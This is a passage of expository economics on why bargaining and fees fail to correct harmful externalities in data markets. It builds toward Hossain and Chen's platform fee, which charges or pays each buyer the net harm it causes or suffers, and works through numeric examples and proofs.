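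The group closes only if the seller agrees to limit the number of copies, so a deal would probably have to include paying the seller to withhold data. The seller is in a strong position because C buys at a loss only to avoid the larger loss from refusing, and the seller can make refusal worse by supplying more of C's rivals. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* studies one party that contracts with many others who affect each other. If the contracts are public, the outcome is inefficient because each contract changes what the others would get by refusing. The seller can reach an efficient outcome if each firm's contract can depend on what the other firms say, but does so by threatening any firm that refuses with the harshest possible punishment. This stops working when there are many firms and some noise, because no single firm's answer makes much difference.

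### Private information

In these examples everyone knows everyone else's numbers, but real firms would not. Suppose C's net gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6 and only C knows it. A loses 3 if C buys, so, leaving B aside, C should stay out whenever its net gain is below 3. If A can make only one offer to pay C to stay out, its best offer is 1.5, since a higher one would succeed more often but leave A with less on average. C accepts only if its net gain is below 1.5, so half of the worthwhile deals fail.

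Letting C name the price would solve this problem, as long as C knows that A loses exactly 3. C would ask for slightly less than 3 whenever staying out cost it less than that. But A's loss is probably private too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private information and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that they make every worthwhile deal unless an outsider contributes money.

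Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page extended this to rights over harmful activities. As Medema explains, they found that the best achievable bargain favours whoever holds the right. Too many firms will buy if they may buy freely, and too few will if rivals may block purchases. So the assignment of rights affects the outcome even if meeting and writing contracts cost nothing. Medema concludes that the theorem fails under private information and the strategic behaviour it allows, although some bargains still succeed.

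Economists have designed procedures that give people a reason to reveal what they know. Medema notes that these procedures need some central organisation, which removes much of the appeal of private bargaining. This need would be a smaller drawback in a data market, where a platform already mediates between the buyers and the seller.

### Large groups and unstable deals

Private information is a much bigger problem when there are more participants. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. Each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that the proposal is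 worthwhile.

Suppose a firm needs the consent of 100 rivals to buy a dataset. The purchase is worth 250 to the firm, and each rival loses either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The total loss will be about 200, so the purchase is almost certainly worthwhile. But a rival who loses 1 can claim to lose 3, and one false claim among a hundred hardly affects whether the deal goes through. The firm would have to pay nearly every rival 3, or about 300 in total, so it abandons the purchase.

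Deals among three or more parties can be unstable even when everyone has full information, as Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued in 1981. For example, suppose three parties can gain 10 together, and any two can gain 8 without the third. An equal split of the 10 gives any two of them less than 7 between them, so they would do better to leave and share 8. But if they take 4 each, the excluded party can offer one of them 5 and keep 3. Every arrangement is open to a better offer. Game theorists say that the core, the set of agreements that no group wants to leave, is empty.

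The three data buyers can face a similar difficulty. Suppose each firm expects that if it leaves, the other two will still make the best deal they can with each other. The firm that leaves will then buy the dataset.

| Firm that walks out | What the other two do | Payoff of the firm that left |
|---|---|---|
| A | B buys and C stays out | 6 |
| B | A buys and C stays out | 2 |
| C | A and B both buy | −4 |

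To keep all three firms in the deal, the payoffs must be at least 6, 2 and −4, which add up to 4. The deal produces only 3, so at least one firm will want to leave. If the firms instead expect the whole deal to collapse when anyone leaves, they need only 3, −1 and −4, and the 3 can be divided in many ways. But the deal then depends on a threat to abandon negotiations if a firm leaves, and the remaining firms would have no reason to carry it out.

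### A fee on top of a bargain

If bargaining often fails, a platform might as well charge a fee. But the fee can do damage if the firms can also bargain.

Coase pointed to a problem with taxing only one side. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, and the factory could prevent it with a device that costs $90. A $100 tax makes the factory install the device, which wastes $50 if the residents could avoid the damage by moving at a cost of $40. Coase concluded that a tax on the factory would need a matching tax on residents for the costs their presence imposes on it. Pigou's rule offers another solution because it measures harm at the best outcome, where the smoke costs the residents only the $40 of moving. The factory would pay a $40 tax rather than install the device, and the residents would move. Coase accepted that a tax on the true fall in production would avoid the waste, but could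 not imagine how anyone would collect the data needed to set it. A data platform would face the same problem if B could make up most of its loss by buying a different dataset, since the harm would then be much less than 3.

James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine objected in 1962 on different grounds, that people may bargain after the tax is in place and so correct for the same harm twice. Turvey (2000) gave this as one reason that setting a tax equal to the difference between social and private cost was "too simple a notion" in *On Divergences between Social Cost and Private Cost*, a reprint of a 1963 article.

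In the three-firm example, a fee of 6 leads to the best outcome as long as the firms don't bargain. A buys and keeps a surplus of 3, but B and C still lose 3 each, and the platform keeps the fee. If the firms can bargain, B and C would together pay up to 6 to stop A from buying, and A would accept anything above 3.

| | A | B | C | Platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 6, no bargaining | 3 | −3 | −3 | 6 | 3 |
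| Fee of 6, B and C pay A 2 each to stay out | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Each firm gains 1 from the second arrangement and the platform loses 6, so welfare falls from 3 to 0. The fee had already made A take the harm into account, and the bargain made A count it a second time.

A platform that wants only A to buy needs a fee between 5 and 9 if the firms cannot bargain. If they bargain perfectly, any fee above 3 stops A from buying. No single fee works in both cases, so the platform would need to know how well the firms bargain.

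The problem goes away if the money stays among the firms. If the platform refunds the money it collects equally to the three, A would lose 5 if it were stopped, and its rivals would gain only 2 because they would lose their refunds. Paying B and C 3 each as compensation would also work. *Coasean Bargaining in the Presence of Pigouvian Taxation* (MacKenzie and Ohndorf, 2015) quotes Turvey, who also links the problem to where the money goes, saying that a tax may prevent the best outcome when the victim does not receive the money.

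Supporters of Pigou's tax have generally conceded the point for small groups and replied that large groups cannot bargain anyway. That seems right for a dataset with hundreds of potential buyers, but it is less reassuring for an industry with three or four firms that know each other well. But B and C would both have to contribute to stop A, and they might fail for the same reasons they failed to stop each other.

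MacKenzie and Ohndorf also found a case in which a tax helps people who do bargain. They assume that nobody holds a clear right at first, so the two sides fight over it through lawsuits or lobbying, and bargain once one side has won. A tax makes the right less valuable, so the two sides spend less on fighting for it. For example, if a tax reduces what they waste on the fight from 10 to 6, but causes a loss of 2 by discouraging too much activity, the net gain is 2. This could be relevant to data, where it is often unclear who holds which rights.

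### Property rights in data

Bargaining requires clear rights, so one response to the problems of data markets is to create such rights. The effect depends a great deal on who gets them.

A stronger right for sellers would make promises of exclusive access easier to enforce. But a seller has no reason to consider B's and C's losses unless B and C pay. A right for rivals to block purchases would make A pay for the harm. However, A would need every competitor's consent, and established firms could use the right to keep newcomers out.

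Most proposals would give the right to the people the data describe. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, among others, have argued that people should control their data and be paid for it. Ownership could help with privacy harm, but it would do little for firms in B's position, because people selling their records would weigh the payment against their own losses and ignore the business a competitor loses.

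Data ownership may not even work well for the owners. In a preliminary draft, *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, Galperti and Perego (2022) model platforms that acquire consumers' records and use them to connect consumers with sellers. They first assume that platforms trade the records without consumers' consent. Each record goes to the platform that can profit most from it, regardless of the effect on consumers. They then let consumers decide whether to sell their records and to which platform. Total welfare can be lower than in the first case, because each sale changes a platform's database, which can affect other consumers.

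Suppose a platform has three customers and a seller cannot tell them apart. One would pay 10 for a product and the other two would pay 4 each. The seller charges 4, which brings in 12, because charging 10 would bring in only 10. The first customer saves 6. Then one of the other two moves their record to another platform in return for a small payment. A price of 4 would now bring in only 8, so the seller raises the price to 10. The first customer loses the saving of 6, which the customer who moved had no reason to consider.

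This problem disappears in Galperti and Perego's model if every platform sells directly to consumers. A second one remains, because a platform that has bought a record can use it however it likes. To make the outcome fully efficient, Galperti and Perego add markets in which people trade the *uses* of their records as well as the records. This requires a very large number of markets, and they doubt that simple institutions could easily achieve the same result.

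Their model also assumes that only one platform can own a record at a time, which makes records rival goods. Galperti and Perego call this a strong assumption that may not describe all data markets. Without it, a consumer who sold a record to one platform could sell it again to that platform's competitors, and each further sale could reduce the record's value to the first buyer.

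## What changes when a good can be copied for many buyers

Sellers in a data market routinely sell one record to several platforms, which disrupts the usual way of setting prices, even leaving harm aside.

### One cost shared by all users

A loaf is worth baking if one customer values it at more than it costs. A non-rival good serves everybody at once, so what matters is how much all its users value it together. Paul Samuelson stated the rule in 1954. Producers should supply more of the good until

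v₁′(q) + v₂′(q) + … + vₙ′(q) = c,

where vᵢ′(q) is what slightly more of the good is worth to user i, and c is the cost of producing it once. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive this Samuelson condition for Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. Extra space is worth the extra rent if their two valuations add up to it, even if neither would pay that much alone.

For example, three firms could share a dataset that costs 12 to collect for each month it covers. If it covers q months, the last month is worth 10 − q to the first firm, 8 − q to the second and 6 − q to the third. No firm would pay 12 for a month on its own. Together they value the last month at 24 − 3q, which equals 12 when q is 4, so the dataset should cover four months.

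The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had already proposed charging each user a personal price equal to that user's marginal benefit. At four months, these prices are 6, 4 and 2, which add up to the cost of 12. At its own price, each firm wants exactly four months. Lindahl's scheme gives users the same amount at different prices, unlike an ordinary market, where people buy different amounts at the same price.

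But firms have a reason to lie about their benefits. If the third firm claims that the data are worthless to it, the other two will still pay for three months of data, which the third firm gets free and values at 13.5. If it had told the truth, it would have received four months worth 16 and paid 8, for a net gain of only 8. A seller who can exclude non-payers can discourage the lie, but only by threatening to withhold a copy that costs nothing to supply.

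### Free copies and the cost of creating data

Once a dataset exists, every firm with a use for it should have it, as long as that use harms nobody. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that information should be free apart from the cost of transmitting it, but that nobody has a reason to produce it if the price is zero. Property rights let producers charge for information, but to the extent that they succeed in charging, people use it too little.

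The dataset in the three-firm example is worth 11 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. Without any harm, the seller would face these choices:

| Price per copy | Buyers | Seller's revenue | Worth to the buyers before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B and C | 0 | 22 |
| 4 | A, B and C | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | A and B | 14 | 18 |
| 11 | A | 11 | 11 |

A seller free to choose a single price would charge 7, and C would go without a copy it values at 4. If the dataset cost 16 to create, no single price would cover that cost, even though the dataset is worth 22 to the firms combined. Personal prices of 8, 5 and 3 would cover it and leave every firm better off.

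Forcing owners to share can therefore reduce welfare. *Industrial data sharing and data readiness* (Jorzik, Kirchhof and Mueller-Langer, 2023) models a manufacturer that generates data and another company that could reuse them. In the model, compulsory sharing can raise or lower welfare, depending partly on how much competition hurts the manufacturer. If the required amount is so high that the manufacturer stops creating data, welfare always falls.

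### Data as an input for many firms

Wide use of data can also make a whole economy more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer. Each hospital could train it on its own patients' images, or every developer could use images from all hospitals. The second would probably produce better software, but a single hospital might not earn enough from its images to be willing to sell them.

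In their model, each unit a firm sells generates one unit of data. The data a firm can use are

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y,

where Y is the output of each firm, N is the number of firms, x is the share of its own data that the firm uses, and x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it can use. The weight α reflects how useful its own data are compared with everyone else's. N appears because a firm can learn from all the others at once. If firms share nothing, x̃ is 0 and N drops out.

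Data ownership matters a great deal in this model. Firms that own data use too much of it themselves because they ignore customers' privacy, and they may sell too little because they fear that a better-informed competitor will displace them. Consumers who own their data weigh the loss of privacy against the income from selling to many firms. They still sell slightly too little, because firms' mark-ups on ordinary products hold down the price of data. They sell √((σ − 1)/σ) of the optimal amount, where σ measures how easily shoppers switch between products, which is 87 percent when σ is 4.

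A ban on data sales protects privacy but slows growth. Jones and Tonetti think the exponent η, which measures how strongly data raise output, might be between 0.03 and 0.10. With an η of 0.06, a σ of 4 and a population growing by 1 percent a year, their formulas imply that income per person grows by about 0.40 percent a year with broad sharing and 0.33 percent under a ban. Limiting each firm to ten buyers would slow growth as much as a ban, because the number of firms learning from each dataset would not rise as the economy grew.

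Jones and Tonetti deliberately assume that Coase's bargaining fails, because consumers cannot promise to sell their data to only one firm. They also assume that when one firm displaces another, ownership changes hands with no loss to society. The harm of 3 in the three-firm example is a real loss, so their case for broad sharing does not directly apply there.

### The number of harmful links

If a seller had only one copy of a good, the firm that bought it would harm its n − 1 rivals. When copying is free, all n firms can buy the good. If they all do, each harms the other n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) cases of one firm harming another. That is 6 cases with three firms, 90 with ten and 9,900 with a hundred.

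If every firm has a net gain of g and each link does harm of h, the buyers' combined payoff when all buy is n[g − (n − 1)h]. With a net gain of 9 and a harm of 3, the combined payoff is 12 for two firms, zero for four and −15 for five. Each firm still buys, because its own net gain from buying is 9 in every case.

The harm a purchase does to each rival may shrink as the number of firms grows. For instance, if the firms compete for a fixed group of customers, a purchase might cost the rivals 6 in total, however many there are. Total harm would then grow in proportion to the number of buyers rather than roughly with its square.

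### Exclusive sales and degraded copies

One remedy is to restore scarcity by selling a single copy. In an auction among the three firms, A would bid up to 14, because the dataset is worth 11 to it and winning also avoids the harm of 3 it would suffer if a rival won. B would bid up to 10 and C up to 7. A would win and pay about 10, which is more than the 6 the seller gets from three copies at 2 each.

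Exclusivity prevents some harm but can also prevent useful purchases. A's copy is worth 11 and harms the others by 6, for a net gain of 5. A copy for B would be worth 7 and do harm of 6, so refusing to supply B forgoes a net gain of 1. VoxEU's *Consumers should own their data* objects more broadly that exclusive rights inhibit the competition that drives innovation.

Sellers could also offer some firms an older or less detailed version. Suppose last year's data are worth 5 to B and 3 to C, and each old copy harms each rival by 1. If A gets the current data and the others get the old data, the total is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, compared with at most 6 when only full copies are sold. This works only because ageing reduces the harm by more than it reduces the value. If it halved both, B's copy would add 0.5 instead of 1. Sellers also choose versions for profit, and the most profitable version may not be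 the least harmful.

### Sellers who cannot promise to stop

Both remedies depend on the seller keeping its word after the first sale. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2023), in *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, point out that a seller can rename a dataset, combine its variables or add a little noise, then sell what is practically the same product. This would be difficult to prove in court, and each customer might wait for another to pay for the lawsuit.

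In one model, a dataset is worth less to its owners as more firms acquire it. A seller who could commit to making no later sales would sell to half the market at once. Without that commitment, the seller sells to some of the remaining firms in every period, and early buyers pay less because they expect this.

Suppose there are 120 firms that might buy, and a payment next period is worth 0.96 of the same payment now. The committed seller supplies 60 firms. The uncommitted seller supplies 20 in the first period, about 17 in the second and 14 in the third, and eventually reaches almost all of them. The formulas imply that even the first firms to buy from the uncommitted seller pay only a third of the price a committed seller could charge. The uncommitted seller's total revenue is also a third of the committed seller's, so it invests less in quality.

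A subscription can solve the problem if old data quickly become useless. Customers pay for one period at a time, so a seller who adds too many customers immediately loses revenue from all of them. Liu and colleagues examined more than 3,600 products on Datarade, a data marketplace, and found that over 90 percent were available by subscription or with charges based on use, 46 percent by one-time purchase, and many by both. Sellers short of money were more likely to sell outright because they needed the revenue early.

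A platform fee works without a promise from the seller because it applies to late buyers as well as early ones. However, the seller could avoid the fee by dealing with firms outside the platform.

### Correcting the fee for the seller's mark-up

The fee of 6 in the three-firm example does not account for the seller, whose price of 2 is all mark-up if copies cost nothing to make. With the seller included, total welfare is the dataset's value to its buyers minus the harm they cause.

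| Who buys | Worth to buyers | Harm | Total welfare | Fee that leads to this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 9 |
| A | 11 | 6 | 5 | Between 5 and 9 |
| A and B | 18 | 12 | 6 | Between 2 and 5 |
| A, B and C | 22 | 18 | 4 | Below 2 |

A fee of 6 wrongly excludes B. B's copy is worth 7 and causes harm of 6, but B would have to pay 8: the fee of 6 plus a price of 2 that reflects no cost to anyone. The corrected rule is

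fee = harm to others − (price − cost of making a copy).

This gives 6 − 2 = 4. The total price per buyer is then 6, which equals the harm, so A and B buy and C does not. Any fee between 2 and 5 leads to the same purchases.

The correction leaves the seller 2 better off than the fee of 6 does, and the buyers and the platform together 1 worse off. It is therefore an improvement only if the seller's income counts. A platform that works only for its buyers would keep the fee at 6.

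The correction also requires that sellers not change their prices in response to the fee rule. If the platform recalculated the fee whenever the price changed, a seller could raise the price from 2 to 100 and the fee would fall from 4 to −94. Buyers would still pay 6, and the platform would pay the other 94. The platform could prevent this by fixing the fee in advance or capping the price it uses in the calculation.

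Another complication is that the mark-up pays for creating the data. Suppose the dataset costs 5 to create. Without a fee, the seller collects 6 and creates it, although the total is then 4 − 5 = −1. With a fee of 4, the total would be 6 − 5 = 1, but the seller would collect only 4 and create nothing. The platform collects 8 in fees if the dataset is created, so it could get the seller to create it by paying a fixed sum slightly above 1.

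### Buchanan's objection to taxing a monopolist

The mark-up correction is a version of a point James Buchanan made in 1969. A monopolist already sells too little in order to keep its price high, so a Pigouvian tax can make matters worse by reducing sales further.

For example, suppose a monopolist with no costs can sell q units at a price of 12 − q. Without a tax, it sells 6 units. The table shows what happens when each unit causes harm of 3 and when each unit causes harm of 9.

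| Harm per unit | Welfare with no tax | Welfare with a tax equal to the harm | Best tax | Welfare with the best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 30.4 | −6 | 40.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.4 | 6 | 4.5 |

When the harm is 3, the best quantity is 9 units, which is more than the monopolist sells without a tax, so the best policy is a subsidy of 6 even though the product is harmful. When the harm is 9, the best quantity is 3 units, so a tax helps, but it should be smaller than the harm.

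Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, similarly qualify Buchanan's result, finding that a Pigouvian tax on a monopolist may still be useful if the distortion from its market power is small. The effect of a fee on data sales therefore depends on the sellers' mark-up. A fee equal to the harm does little damage if competition keeps prices low, but it could exclude many worthwhile buyers if each seller has a dataset that nobody else can match.

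### A market for each harm

Instead of setting fees, one could try to create the missing markets. *The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow, 1969) showed how to treat each effect of one person on another as a separate commodity with its own price. In the three-firm example, "B's exposure to A's purchase" would be one commodity and "C's exposure to A's purchase" another. A would pay 3 for each, as well as the price of the dataset.

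Lindahl's personal prices can be extended to cover harm. For example, suppose A's purchase is worth 11 to A and −3 each to B and C. The total is 5 and a copy costs nothing to make, so A should buy. The total is 1 for B's purchase and −2 for C's, so B should buy and C should not.

Arrow saw two obstacles to markets for externalities. The first is that a supplier must be able to deliver the commodity to one person without delivering it to others, which is impossible for clean air. The second is that each market has only one buyer and one seller, so competition cannot push the price to the right level. A hundred firms would need 9,900 such markets for a single dataset. A platform could avoid the negotiations by charging each buyer the total it would have paid in these markets, but the platform would have to estimate the harms.

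David Starrett, who had been Arrow's student (Berta 2017, *On the definition of externality as a missing market*), raised a deeper objection in 1972. For example, the laundry next to the factory loses 10 for each unit of smoke until it closes at 8 units, and nothing after that. At any positive price for pollution permits, it would therefore want to close and sell an unlimited number of them. At a price of zero, it would sell none, while the factory would want 12. So no price can balance supply and demand.

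Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, accept that Arrow's markets fail in this way but attribute the failure to how he set them up rather than to externalities as such. In the laundry example, the result depends on how many permits the laundry may sell. If the limit is 8, a price of 10 balances the market, because at that price the factory wants 2 permits and the laundry is willing to sell any number up to the limit. If the limit is 12, the market fails again, because the laundry would rather close and sell all 12.

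The problem is milder for a single dataset because a firm can consent only once to each rival's purchase. The problem could return if sellers kept releasing slightly altered versions and a struggling firm found it more profitable to sell consents than to stay in business.

### Helpful spillovers

Purchases can also benefit other firms, in which case the same rule implies a subsidy. Suppose A, B and C make parts for the same product, and each firm's copy of the dataset is worth 0.5 to each of the others. The dataset is now worth only 1 to C, so C will not pay 2 for it. But C's copy would cost nothing to make and would be worth 2 in total, 1 to C and 1 to the other firms.

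A benefit of 1 counts as a harm of −1, so the corrected rule gives a fee of −1 − 2 = −3. C pays 2 for the dataset and receives a subsidy of 3, so it buys. The two parts of the correction now work in the same direction, because the mark-up and the unpaid benefit both lead to too few purchases. When purchases do harm, the two partly offset each other.

Subsidies are harder to run than fees because somebody has to fund them. Paying 3 to each of three buyers costs the platform 9, more than the 6 that the seller earns. *Business-to-Business data sharing* (Martens, de Streel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that intermediaries could sometimes collect part of the gains from shared data and redistribute it. But it adds that governments may have to intervene for pooled health data, where the whole public benefits and an individual health service cannot charge for its contribution.

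People don't always do too little of something that helps others. Olson and Zeckhauser, in *The Efficient Production of External Economies*, trace this point to examples by James Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis. An exception can arise when one firm's helpful action makes several others unnecessary.

Suppose a survey would earn firm 1 a benefit of 4 at a cost of 5, so firm 1 does not do it. Firms 2 and 3 each pay 4 for their own survey, which earns them 6 and helps nobody else. The three firms' total gain, net of costs, is 4. If firm 1 did its survey, firms 2 and 3 could use it, gain 5 each and skip their own, and the total would be 9. The best outcome therefore has one survey instead of two. A subsidy for firm 1 would achieve this, but a subsidy for every survey might just encourage firms 2 and 3 to keep doing their own.

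## A platform fee equal to the net harm each buyer causes

Someone has to fund a subsidy for helpful purchases, and a tax on harmful ones leaves the victims worse off unless they receive the money. Hossain and Chen's fee deals with both problems by moving money among the buyers. The platform charges those that cause more harm than they suffer and pays those that suffer more than they cause. Hossain and Chen published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. Their strongest results are for separate harm, and they begin with the case where every buyer already knows what each dataset is worth to it.

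### Buyers, sellers and payoffs

The model has n buyers and k sellers. Each seller offers one dataset at a fixed price and cannot refuse a buyer. The buyers order at the same time, and each can order any set of datasets, including none.

A buyer can choose among 2ᵏ combinations of k datasets, which is more than a million for 20 datasets. This is one reason Hossain and Chen study fixed prices instead of designing an auction. Buyers could hardly work out a bid for every combination, and they often learn what data are worth only by using them. Adding up bids for single datasets would not work either, because the datasets may overlap and a second may add little to the first.

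If γᵢ is buyer i's order, the buyer's payoff is

uᵢ = gᵢ(γᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ eᵢⱼ(γⱼ) − Tᵢ.

The first term, gᵢ(γᵢ), is the net gain from the order. Each eᵢⱼ(γⱼ) is the harm that buyer j's order does to buyer i, and Tᵢ is the platform's fee. Gains and harms can be uncertain, in which case these are averages. The harm is separate, so it depends only on j's order. (Joint harm, which depends on both orders, needs a different analysis.)

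Hossain and Chen measure the value of an order, its price and the total harm it does to all other buyers on a common scale from 0 to 1. Because total harm cannot exceed 1, the harm to each rival must shrink as the number of rivals grows. If every purchase harmed every rival by a fixed amount, a larger industry would need a larger scale, and the losses the model permits would grow with it.

The model counts only buyers' welfare. It leaves out sellers, the firms' customers, the people the data describe, and competitors who do not use the platform, although a purchase can hurt those competitors just as much.

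Hossain and Chen measure how far self-interest falls short by welfare regret, the best attainable welfare minus the welfare of the best equilibrium. A difference is easier to combine with the standard measures of how well buyers learn than a ratio, which many economists would use instead. A ratio would also make little sense for the three firms, whose total welfare is −2 in equilibrium and 3 at best, so their welfare regret is 5.

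### The largest possible loss without a fee

Without a fee, every buyer chooses the order with the highest net gain, as the three firms did. Hossain and Chen show in Proposition 1 that the resulting welfare regret can be as large as n, the maximum the scale permits.

Welfare would rise by at most n if all the buyers switched from their dominant orders to the orders that maximise welfare. No buyer's net gain would rise, because each already had the highest one available. The only improvement would come from less harm, and each of the n buyers causes harm of at most 1.

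To show that the loss can come arbitrarily close to n, Hossain and Chen construct a market with n buyers and n sellers in which each buyer has a different favourite seller. A buyer who orders only from its favourite has a net gain of 1 and harms each of the other buyers by 1/(n − 1), for a total harm of 1. Any other purchase gives it a net gain of 1 − ε, where ε is a very small number, and harms nobody.

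Every buyer orders from its favourite. Each gains 1, suffers harm of 1/(n − 1) from each of the n − 1 others, and ends up with 0. If they had all settled for the slightly worse option, each would have had 1 − ε. With ten buyers and an ε of 0.01, their total is 0 when it could have been 9.9. Each buyer pursues an extra 0.01 and ends up losing 0.99, much like the two students in the rat race.

This market is contrived, since every buyer has a harmless alternative that is almost as good as its favourite. Losses in real markets could be far smaller. In the three-firm example, each purchase causes harm of 6, so by the same argument the loss is at most 3 × 6 = 18. The actual loss is 5.

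### The fee

The platform chooses a fee share α between 0 and 1 and charges buyer i

Tᵢ = α [Σⱼ≠ᵢ êⱼᵢ(γᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ êᵢⱼ(γⱼ)].

The first sum is the harm that buyer i's order does to the other buyers, and the second is the harm that their orders do to buyer i. The hats mark the platform's predictions, which Hossain and Chen suggest making with machine-learning models. The platform charges no fee when α is 0 and the whole predicted net harm when α is 1.

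When α is 1, the first sum is Pigou's tax, or a gross fee. Subtracting the second sum turns it into a net fee. Only the first sum changes what buyers do, because the second depends entirely on what other firms order, so buyer i can't change the amount it receives. The platform could therefore show the first sum next to the price of each order and calculate the second after all the orders are in.

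The fees add up to zero. If the platform predicts that A's order will harm B by 3, and α is 1, it charges A 3 and pays B 3. The same is true of every pair of firms. The sum is zero even when the predictions are wrong, because the platform uses the same prediction for the charge and the payment.

A platform that wants revenue can add the same amount c to every firm's fee, which brings in nc. Hossain and Chen write the fee this way in their conference slides and suggest thinking of negative fees as discounts. The constant does not affect firms' choices as long as they pay it whether or not they order anything. A firm could avoid it by leaving the platform, but the model does not include that option. If a firm with a negative fee orders nothing, it has no bill to discount, so the platform would have to send it money.

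The fee resembles the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an auction in which each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others. In that auction, participants report what the items are worth to them and the auctioneer decides who gets what. Under Hossain and Chen's fee, buyers make their own decisions and the platform doesn't need to know anyone's net gain. But the platform does need to know the harms, and firms may not report them truthfully if asked.

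### Why the loss shrinks as the fee share rises

Hossain and Chen prove in Theorem 1 that each buyer still has a dominant strategy under the fee, and that welfare regret is at most n(1 − α) plus a term for prediction error.

For the proof, let Hᵢ(γ) be the total harm that buyer i does to the others by ordering γ, and let Ĥᵢ(γ) be the platform's prediction of it. The part of buyer i's payoff that depends on its own order is

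gᵢ(γᵢ) − αĤᵢ(γᵢ).

This expression doesn't depend on any other buyer's order, so the order that maximizes it is best for buyer i whatever the others do. This proves the first part. Let dᵢ be that order, and let sᵢ be buyer i's order in the outcome with the highest welfare.

The second part compares the two outcomes. Because the fees cancel, welfare is the sum of all net gains minus all harms. The harms can be grouped by the buyer who causes them, so buyer i's contribution to welfare is gᵢ − Hᵢ. By choosing dᵢ instead of sᵢ, the buyer adds

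[Hᵢ(dᵢ) − Hᵢ(sᵢ)] − [gᵢ(dᵢ) − gᵢ(sᵢ)]

to the regret, which is the extra harm minus the extra gain.

The buyer prefers dᵢ after paying the fee, so its extra gain must be at least as large as the extra charge:

gᵢ(dᵢ) − gᵢ(sᵢ) ≥ α[Ĥᵢ(dᵢ) − Ĥᵢ(sᵢ)].

Suppose first that the predictions are exact. The extra gain then offsets at least a fraction α of the extra harm, so the buyer adds at most (1 − α)[Hᵢ(dᵢ) − Hᵢ(sᵢ)] to the regret. Total harm from one buyer is at most 1, so each buyer adds at most 1 − α, and the regret over n buyers is at most n(1 − α).

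For example, a buyer who pays for 60 percent of the harm it causes will cause an extra unit of harm only if it gains at least 0.6 from doing so, so the net loss to the group from that unit is at most 0.4. A buyer who pays for all of the harm never causes a net loss.

If the predictions are wrong, Hossain and Chen add an error term Δ. For each pair of buyers, they take the largest difference between the prediction errors for any two orders, and Δ is the sum of these differences. An error that is the same for every order, including an order for nothing, does not matter because it does not change which order is best. The inequality above gives a slightly smaller limit, n(1 − α) + αΔ. The factor α makes sense because the platform charges nothing when α is zero, so bad predictions cannot affect anyone's order.

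### A market that reaches the limit

Hossain and Chen also prove that no better guarantee holds for all markets. Their example has two sellers, X and Y, and buyers who all have the same gains and do the same harm.

| Order | Net gain | Total harm to others | Net gain minus the charge for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y only | 1 − α − ε | 0 | 1 − α − ε |
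| X and Y | 1 | 1 | 1 − α |

Every buyer orders both datasets because doing so leaves the buyer better off by ε after the charge. The group's total is therefore n − n = 0. If everyone had ordered only Y, the total would have been n(1 − α − ε), so the regret approaches n(1 − α) as ε shrinks.

With ten buyers, an α of 0.6 and an ε of 0.01, adding X to an order raises the net gain by 0.61. The charge for adding X is 0.6, so each buyer adds it and does harm of 1. The buyers' total is 0 instead of 3.9.

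The gains in this example depend on α, so the worst market differs for each fee share. Where firms make yes-or-no decisions, welfare changes only when the fee is large enough to make some firm change its order. The theorem therefore does not imply that raising α improves a given market at a steady rate.

### The fee for the three firms

In the three-firm example, buying the dataset adds 6α to a firm's fee. Firm A has a net gain of 9, so it always buys. Firm B has a net gain of 5, so it buys when α is below 5/6, and firm C has a net gain of 2, so it buys when α is below 1/3.

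| Fee share α | Who buys | Buyers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A, B and C | 9 + 5 + 2 − 18 = −2 |
| Between 1/3 and 5/6 | A and B | 9 + 5 − 12 = 2 |
| Above 5/6 | A | 9 − 6 = 3 |

Each firm in this example can cause harm of up to 6, so the guaranteed limit on regret is 3 × 6 × (1 − α). At an α of 0.5, that limit is 9, much higher than the actual regret of 1.

The fees and payoffs at three levels of α are:

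| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee at α = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff at α = 0 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Fee at α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Payoff at α = 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 |
| Fee at α = 1 | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Payoff at α = 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At an α of 1, A pays 6 and its rivals receive 3 each, which equals the harm A's purchase does to each of them. Compared with no fee, A is no worse off, B gains 1 and C gains 4. Under the gross fee of 6, A made the same purchase, but B and C ended up with −3 each and the platform kept the money. Compensation also avoids correcting twice for the same harm, because B and C no longer have a reason to pay A not to buy.

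A fee can affect behaviour even if nobody pays it. When α is 0.25, all three firms buy, and each causes and suffers harm of 6, so all the fees are zero. But if C stopped buying, it would receive 1.5. It keeps buying only because its net gain of 2 is larger.

When α is 1 and the predictions are exact, each firm's compensation equals the harm it suffers, so its payoff is its net gain minus the harm it causes. A firm can always order nothing for a payoff of 0, so no firm ends up with less than that.

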